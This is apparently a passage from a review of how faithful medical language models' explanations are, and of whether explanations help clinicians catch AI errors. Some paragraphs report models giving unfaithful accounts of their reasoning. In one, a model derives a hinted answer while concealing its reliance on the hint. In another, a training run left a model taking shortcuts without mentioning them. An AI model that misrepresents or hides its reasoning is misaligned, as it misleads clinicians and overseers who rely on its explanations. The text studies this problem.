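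Bolla and colleagues use nearly the same idea in their Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS):

CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Bolla and colleagues tested the concepts that models cited to explain their answers. They deleted each cited concept from the question, one at a time, and checked whether the model's answer changed. Across six models and 150 MedQA questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer for an average of 23.3% of the concepts. They conclude that only that share was "causally necessary".

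The newborn's case is their worked example. GPT-4o-mini answered A, low parathyroid hormone, and cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Still A | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to B | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Still A | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

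The score is 3/5, or 0.60, well above average, but the last two concepts aren't in the case description. DiGeorge syndrome is the diagnosis the candidate has to infer, and hypoparathyroidism is another name for what option A describes. If the researchers deleted option A, the model had to choose another answer, and if they deleted nothing, the answer changed by chance. Neither possibility shows that the model reasoned from chromosome 22 to the parathyroid glands. Without DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, the score is 1/3.

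The mother's substance use better illustrates what the test can do. It has no bearing on the right answer, but the model listed it as a key factor, and removing it did not change the model's answer. A reader could fairly conclude that the explanation included a factor that played no part in producing the answer.

### When several clues are enough

A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored its evidence. Suppose a cardiologist diagnoses a heart attack and cites crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack, and a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If any one of these were missing, she would still make the same diagnosis. Her CFS would therefore be zero, even though she used all three findings and said so.

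Exam questions are prone to this problem because they often contain several clues to one disease. In Afolabi and colleagues' example, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin with silver hair, and large microbe-filled spaces in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited disorder of immunity and pigment. Either the silver hair or the blood cells would be enough to identify it among the five options. The researchers first blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information.

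Jiang and colleagues note that, in general, removing a single step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that another step duplicates. The duplication may also be inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe the "Hydra effect", in which another internal route takes over when researchers block the first. They add that edited text may be unlike anything the model normally reads, so its answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction marks caused little trouble of this kind, but don't rule it out.

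Redundancy may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical concepts. They advise clinicians to be wary of explanations that rely on symptoms, but symptoms tend to occur together. If a patient with pneumonia has a fever, a cough and breathlessness, a model can lose one of them and still have enough information to reach the same answer.

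Removing the cited clues in combination would help test whether the answer depended on them. Five clues have 31 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to test. If a model still gave the same answer with all five removed, redundancy among them could not explain that result.

### When the answer would have changed anyway

Chance can distort the scores in the opposite direction. Language models often generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times. Answer consistency, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96.

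These figures allow a rough check on the ablation results. If a model gives its most common answer in a share p of runs, a second run can match the first at most p of the time, because no answer occurs more often than that. Two runs of an unchanged question will therefore disagree at least 1 − p of the time. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its medical content, and counted how often the answer survived. The table compares the three ways in which an answer could change:

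| Model | After removing a cited concept | After simply asking again (minimum) | After harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |

For GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, rewording a question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had called important, so their scores may reflect only instability. For the other three models, removal changed the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than rewording did, which is some evidence that the cited concepts mattered. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers fairly variable. If the researchers used a lower temperature for the removals, chance would explain fewer of the changed answers.

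The answer was also unstable in the newborn's case, where GPT-4o-mini switched from A to C (cri-du-chat syndrome) after one of the three rewordings. Since rewording alone can change the model's answer, a change after removing the heart defect could easily be a coincidence.

Instability also offers a simpler explanation for why the average CFS was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalize them. But a model is usually less confident in the answers it gets wrong. If it gives two options probabilities of 55% and 45%, almost any edit could change its answer, while a model that is 99% confident will keep its answer when a clue is removed. This would also explain why scores were higher on hard questions (an average of 0.382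 for MiniMax) than on easy ones (0.035).

The study also reports a correlation of −0.466 between answer consistency and CFS, and concludes that consistent answers are a misleading sign of faithful reasoning. Some of that correlation comes from how the two are measured, because a model that gives the same answer every time to the full question will tend to repeat it when a clue is missing, and CFS counts only changes in the answer.

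Low overlap between the concepts two models cite is weak evidence that they reason differently. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models can agree without sharing reasons. However, when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%. The measure probably treats "cleft palate" and "congenital dysmorphic features" as different concepts.

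### Did removing reasons improve the answers?

Afolabi and colleagues compare two rates to test how removing steps affects predictions. The damage rate is the share of removals that turned a right answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the share that turned a wrong answer right, among questions it first got wrong. The rescue rate was higher for all three models, which they take as likely evidence that the explanations are unfaithful.

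The two rates have very different bases, because the models got only 8 to 14 questions wrong:

| Model | Right at first | Damage rate | Wrong at first | Rescue rate | Right after an average removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% | 90 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% | 84 |

After removal, about 4.6 of ChatGPT-5's 92 right answers (5%) became wrong, and about 2.5 of its 8 wrong answers (31%) became right. The other two models also lost more right answers than they gained. Claude lost about 9.5 and gained 2, which agrees with the fall from 86 to 78 in the detailed results. The main text gives Claude's fall as only one point, apparently by mistake.

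The high rescue rates aren't surprising either, because an unsure model that changes a wrong answer has a fair chance of choosing the right one, whatever the researchers removed. The results are also very imprecise because there were so few wrong answers, and the difference between the two rates was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5.

### Measuring a shift in many answers

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems in *Walk the Talk?* by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They also examine everything in the case, including what the explanation leaves out, so one test can detect both kinds of unfaithfulness.

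In one hiring test, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing post, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else was changed, it still preferred the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. An auditor could similarly change the race in a patient's record and check whether the prediction changes and whether the explanation mentions race.

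For each question, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the case, such as the patient's vital signs, and writes a natural-sounding version of the question without each one.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
3. For each concept, the researchers calculate a causal effect, which is how far its removal shifts the distribution of answers, and an explanation-implied effect, which is how often the explanations treat it as influential.
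4. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in the question.

The shift is measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the model gives each option y with probability P(y) for the original question and P′(y) for the edited one, the divergence is the sum over all options of P′(y) × log(P′(y) / P(y)). It is zero if the probabilities don't change. If a model moves from 90% A and 10% B to 60% A and 40% B, the divergence is about 0.31 with natural logarithms. A test that compared only the most common answers would miss this shift, because the most common answer is A both times.

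A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their influence. Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 MedQA questions about patients, using a statistical model that pools information across questions:

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

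The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, but all three lie above zero. The explanations gave some information about what influenced the answers, which the ablation scores alone couldn't establish, but fell well short of a full account.

One case shows what an explanation can leave out. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at the hospital alert and oriented, and refuses further fluids and food. She appears to have an eating disorder, and the question is which long-term treatment is best.

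| Concept | Effect on Claude's answers | Share of Claude's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Claude's answers depended most on the patient's mental state, which its explanations never mentioned. Mental state may well be a reasonable clue when the options include outpatient and inpatient therapy. But a doctor who had noticed that the young woman was more confused than the notes suggested would not know from the explanations that this could change the recommendation.

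The correlation ignores the size of the effects, which makes some scores hard to interpret. In the same case, GPT-4o's answers changed very little when the researchers removed any of these three concepts (0.04, 0.02 and 0.04). Its low score of 0.13 therefore depends partly on the order of very small effects. Redundant clues also remain a problem because the researchers removed one concept at a time. They acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

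In the medical questions, they removed information but didn't replace it, because they worried that it would be hard to judge whether a small change, such as raising a measure of heart function from 30 to 35, should matter. A clinician could choose changes that clearly should matter, such as replacing the newborn's single great vessel with a malformed tricuspid valve. A model that used the heart defect to reach its answer should then be more likely to choose option D.

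### Models that reason at length

Recent models often write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. There is a reasonable argument that this text should be more faithful than a short justification. If a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, much as a person needs paper for long division. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen on difficult tasks and think researchers should check for it task by task. In medicine, this argument is probably stronger for calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function than for recognizing a disease from silver hair.

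General hint tests give mixed results. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* reports average rates of roughly 70% to 83%, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale between 90% and 98% depending on the detector. Disclosure may be improving, though the studies used different hints and detectors.

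The medical evidence on this point is limited. Ji and colleagues collected complete chains of thought from several reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, but those models are now old. Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models but asked them for only a few sentences.

Training can also make reasoning less open. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that during one training run it had accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

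Developers of medical models could cause a similar problem. If they reward written reasoning for looking sound to a doctor or satisfying a rubric, a model could learn to leave out the parts that look bad, such as a guess or reliance on the referring doctor's opinion. The explanations would then score higher for correctness and plausibility while becoming less faithful.

### Looking inside the model

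Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can sometimes compare them with what the model writes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey's team found some features that worked like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36" plus "something near 60", and others that did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another example, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

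No clinical study seems to have measured the difference between a model's internal and written reasoning yet. Jiang and colleagues found none in their review, which runs to October 2026, but their search wasn't exhaustive. They list Afolabi and colleagues' study as the only clinical ablation test and don't mention Bolla and colleagues or Matton and colleagues.

A study from the same month comes close. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for medical concepts inside 11 open models, including two versions of MedGemma. They worked as follows:

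1. They took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries and sorted them by main diagnosis into 17 broad groups, such as diseases of the circulatory system.
2. They recorded the numbers that each model computed internally as it read each summary.
3. For each group, they calculated how these numbers differed on average from those for all other summaries. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space.
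4. They asked the model to choose the right group for a new summary, added the matching direction to its internal numbers, and measured how much more likely the right choice became.

In the five Qwen models, the probability of the right choice rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. Random directions of the same strength had a much smaller effect, so these models seem to use something like these concepts when they answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about all 11 models, but the evidence for the six Gemma models is weaker. The gains in those models were between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero.

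The study didn't compare these internal concepts with the reasons the models gave, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Its groups are also too broad to test most explanations. To test a paragraph about the newborn's chromosome 22, researchers would need to find the model's internal representation of DiGeorge syndrome, check that it was active before the model chose A, and then suppress it. If the model still chose A, they would have reason to doubt that the paragraph explains the answer, though the model might have reached A another way once the representation was suppressed. Outside researchers could try this on MedGemma, whose internal numbers are public, but not on ChatGPT, which patients are more likely to ask.

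## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, or hide them?

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. A doctor might read a model's reasons, notice that they don't fit the patient, and reject a wrong diagnosis. But the same text might persuade another doctor to accept the diagnosis. Researchers can find out which happens more often by giving clinicians cases to decide, with and without explanations, and scoring the decisions. Experiments so far suggest that written explanations make clinicians somewhat more likely to follow a model's advice, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice when the advice is wrong.

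### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

The natural measure is the accuracy of the clinician's final decision, but an average over all cases can mislead. Let q be the share of cases in which the model's advice is right, a the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and b the clinician's accuracy when the advice is wrong. Then:

overall accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In this invented example, explanations make doctors more willing to follow a model:

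| | Accuracy with right advice (a) | Accuracy with wrong advice (b) | Overall, if the model is right 80% of the time | Overall, if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 88% | 50% | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| With explanations | 93% | 35% | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The explanations hide mistakes from the doctors in both cases, but the average still goes up with the better model. A study therefore has to report b separately to show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Over-reliance means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the general tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

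In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from pictures, saw the diagnosis made by image-recognition software, and answered again. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The net gain of 26 percentage points was large, but it doesn't show those 46 new errors. In 33 of them, the clinician's correct first answer had already matched the software's, so over-reliance on the software doesn't explain the change.

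When clinicians answer before and after seeing a model's advice, researchers can calculate how often they accept good advice and how often they resist bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates for 46 physicians who made 736 decisions with an assistant called CORA. When the physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, though the confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Physicians who thought CORA's citations supported its answer were more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice.

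Researchers also need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake without the model. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors could see its possible diagnoses and brief reasons in only some of them.

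When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they couldn't. Only the 17-point difference could be over-reliance, and it could also be due to chance (P = .09). The assistant improved the doctors' overall performance. They included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations with its help and 62.3% without it. An employee of the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the study.

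Asking doctors whether an explanation helped them is easier than measuring whether it did, but less reliable, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis for persuasive reasons doesn't know she was misled and may well call the explanation helpful. In an experiment with chest X-rays, Kayser and colleagues found that participants rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the AI than when they disagreed with it. Participants also thought an AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than one with written explanations, although both used the same AI. The ratings were somewhat informative, since they were higher when the participant's decision was right. But participants liked text best, and text was worse than heat maps at helping them reject wrong advice.

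### A gain for step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, the quiz Jin and colleagues used to test GPT-4V. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, which is closer to their normal work.

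The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups:

- **No help.** The radiologist saw only the case.
- **Bare diagnosis.** GPT-4 gave its best guess, with no explanation or a short one that mostly repeated the case description.
- **Differential list.** GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought.** GPT-4 argued step by step for a single diagnosis, in about 190 words.

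Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's errors in place. They counted a radiologist as following the advice if the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis or the first one on its list.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no help (95% confidence interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24 | | | | |
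| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Differential list | 30 | 65% for the first item, 80% for any item | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges for following advice come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. The chain-of-thought group has only one figure for wrong diagnoses because GPT-4 never produced a correct chain of thought for a wrong diagnosis.

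Radiologists who received a chain of thought were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who received a list (3.2 to 16.3). All the groups that received help rated it about equally helpful, even though its benefit varied widely.

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so a doctor stops thinking about what might be missing. That could be part of the reason, but in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, and the radiologists needed a reason to prefer it to the first.

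### How much of the gain came from the explanation?

The paper concludes that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Its results support a more limited conclusion.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten. So up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the groups could come from the extra correct diagnosis rather than from the explanations.

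Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Participants' odds of answering correctly were about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with a bare diagnosis. This is the best evidence that the reasoning itself helped. But GPT-4 may have misdiagnosed different cases in different groups, and some cases are much harder than others. With only four or five wrong diagnoses per group, a regression can't do much to adjust for those differences in difficulty.

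They also compared the groups on only those cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good in all three formats. The percentages fit eight of the 20 cases:

| Group | Accuracy on the matched cases |
|---|---|
| No help | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 89.6% |
| Chain of thought | 94.0% |
| Differential list | 95.8% |

The chain of thought's advantage disappeared, and the list did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where help made the most difference. The scores are also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in all or nearly all of these cases, so the comparison can't show whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

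When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it came with a chain of thought, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time if it came with little or no explanation. The chain of thought therefore seems to protect against mistakes only when compared with the list. GPT-4 made just four errors with a chain of thought, so the 30.4% figure could easily have been different with another set of cases.

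When radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4, they often chose another wrong one. The paper reports that GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have averaged fewer than 16 correct answers out of 20. Its members followed at least 90.8% of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses, which gave them an average of at least 14.5 correct answers and left fewer than 1.5 for the four cases GPT-4 got wrong. They rejected GPT-4's diagnosis in nearly three of those four cases, so in at least 45% of those rejections they must have chosen another wrong diagnosis.

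Radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought followed its right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it was incorrect. If they had been checking the reasoning, mistakes in it should have made them hesitate. Perhaps they sensibly confirmed the diagnosis from the scan instead of relying on GPT-4's argument. In the other two groups, radiologists did follow right diagnoses less often when the explanation was flawed, by 9 and 13 percentage points, but those cases may have been harder for both GPT-4 and the radiologists.

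The gain also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills raised the gain over no help from 12.2 to 15.1 points. Adjusting for decision time and the lengths of the advice and the radiologists' answers cut it to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1). The lower figure may understate the gain, because an explanation could work by making a radiologist look at the scan for longer. Adjusting for time would then remove part of the benefit.

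### Good explanations for wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal advice by using the same AI throughout. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mainly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

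Everyone worked under four conditions, with 20 X-rays in each:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a heat map, in which colors mark the parts of the image that most influenced the AI
- the suggestion with a written explanation
- the suggestion with both a heat map and a written explanation

The researchers told participants that they were working with four AIs, but all the suggestions came from the same one. The researchers chose the X-rays so that it was right 70% of the time in every condition.

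Three radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for correctness. They scored explanations of wrong suggestions too, by asking how well the text or heat map picked out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation might correctly describe a shadow at the base of the left lung, for example, even though pneumonia wasn't the cause. Kayser and colleagues called explanations good if they scored in the upper half and poor if they scored in the lower half, which gave four combinations:

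| Suggestion | Explanation | Name in the study | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | Participants were most likely to call the finding definitely rather than maybe present |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | Participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the suggestion with text than with no explanation |
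| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | Participants who rejected the suggestion found heat maps more useful the worse they were, but this wasn't true of text |

Accuracy across all 80 X-rays was about the same in the four conditions, and differences appeared only when the researchers separated right AI suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants given text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Participants given text alone agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Poor text did little to stop participants from agreeing with the AI, which helped their accuracy when the AI was right.

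Combining text with a heat map worked best when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice came with a poor one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with heat maps alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the combination and 4.9 points with heat maps. A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case she is looking at, because she would already have to know whether the advice was right.

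These results are less conclusive than the paper's summary, which refers to severe over-reliance. The evidence that text did more harm than no explanation comes from cases where a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation, while the broader result for wrong suggestions compares text with heat maps. Some differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, though the benefit of combining text and heat maps in matched cases remained significant. The radiologists who set the reference standard also agreed only moderately about which findings were present, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.50, even after the researchers removed the most disputed X-rays.

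Still, the 10.1-point effect is a problem for efforts to make explanations safer by making them more accurate. Explanations score higher with clinicians, rubrics and LLM judges when their statements are true, but in this experiment, true statements about the X-ray made a wrong diagnosis easier to believe.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Spitzer and colleagues recommend written reasoning as a way to support critical evaluation, while Kayser and colleagues warn that it leads to over-reliance. The experiments differed in several ways:

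| | Spitzer and colleagues | Kayser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Radiologists | Students and doctors who were not specialist radiologists |
| Task | Name the diagnosis | Decide whether a suggested finding is present |
| Accuracy of advice | 65% to 80%, depending on the format | 70% in every condition |
| Wrong advice | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | 24 of 80 X-rays |
| Written explanation | About 190 words by GPT-4 | Short text by a small model trained on radiology reports |
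| Assignment | Each participant saw one format | Each participant saw all four conditions |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared explanations with. The 12.2-point gain is the benefit of having GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning rather than no AI. In the X-ray experiment, participants always had the AI's advice, so the results show only what explanations added to it. The closest equivalent among the radiologists is the comparison between a chain of thought and a bare diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, neither the chain of thought nor the text explanations in the X-ray experiment showed a benefit.

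*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fits the same pattern. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, participants' decisions about when to rely on the AI improved by 2 to 4 points overall, but only because they followed right advice more often. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

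The studies still differ on whether text does harm. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice misled more participants when it came with good text, but a chain of thought seems to have made little difference to the radiologists. Expertise seems the most likely reason, since specialists can check the diagnosis against the scan themselves. Length might also have mattered, because a reader has more chances to notice a mistake in 190 words than in one sentence. The task probably doesn't explain the difference. Radiologists had to think of another diagnosis to reject the AI's suggestion, while participants in the X-ray experiment needed only one click, so the radiologists should have depended more on the advice.

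*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, offers a hypothesis that would explain several of these results. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a doctor can quickly check it by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis that comes with a fluent argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. This might be why heat maps were sometimes more useful than text in the X-ray experiment. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the map highlights the patient's collarbone, even a student can see that something is wrong.

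Heat maps aren't a dependable safeguard, though. Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier study in which clinicians failed to catch an AI's bad advice even when the AI explained it by highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray it had treated as important.

### Expertise and timing

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of expertise more directly in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care physicians and people without clinical training looked at images of skin conditions. The researchers compared several kinds of explanation, including text from a language model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay people in the study showed more automation bias when they received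 explanations, and that experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Written explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first.

A hospital could respond by requiring doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's. This might protect them from bad advice, but it could also make good advice less useful, because early advice seems to have more influence whether it is right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

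Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions gave only a category for each mammogram, so over-reliance doesn't require a persuasive argument. It may not be specific to AI either. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

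### Trials with planted errors

Language models now make fewer mistakes, so researchers who wait for natural errors may collect very few. Some have planted errors instead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three vignettes.

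Other physicians, who didn't know which group had written each answer, scored the participants' diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. Since only three of the six vignettes contained errors, the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger still.

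The trial shows that training didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. As Sánchez points out, it doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the flawed recommendations did harm, by making physicians perform worse than they would have on their own, or only deprived them of help that the others received.

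Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult vignettes with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could ask GPT-4 for its reasons, but evidently those reasons didn't persuade them often enough when it was right. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts or held on to their first impressions, though the trial didn't test either explanation.

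Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, separated the effect of a model's answers from the effect of its reasoning. Their 28 physicians ranged from doctors who had just finished their residency to consultant hematologists. Each of them diagnosed five real patients with rare blood diseases, in three steps:

1. The physician read the admission record and gave a diagnosis.
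2. The physician saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1 and answered again.
3. The physician read the model's chain of thought and analysis, then gave a final diagnosis.

The list significantly improved the physicians' scores, mainly among those with less experience in hematology. Adding the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. If this result holds more widely, an AI consultation helps a doctor mostly by reminding her of a disease she hadn't considered, rather than by giving reasons for it.

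Yu and colleagues also looked at cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list. The odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were 46 times as high in these cases after step 2, and 54 times as high after step 3. They conclude that flawed output misleads physicians and that further reasoning can't fix this.

The reasoning clearly didn't help the physicians when the model's list lacked the right diagnosis, but the evidence that it harmed them is weak. The analysis grouped physicians whose answers got worse with those whose answers stayed the same, and a physician who started with the wrong diagnosis and never saw the right one would naturally stay wrong. The estimates are also extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6 to 5,868 for the odds ratio after step 2. Physicians did rate the model's output as less useful in these cases, but they gave those ratings after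 the researchers had revealed the answer, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem before then.

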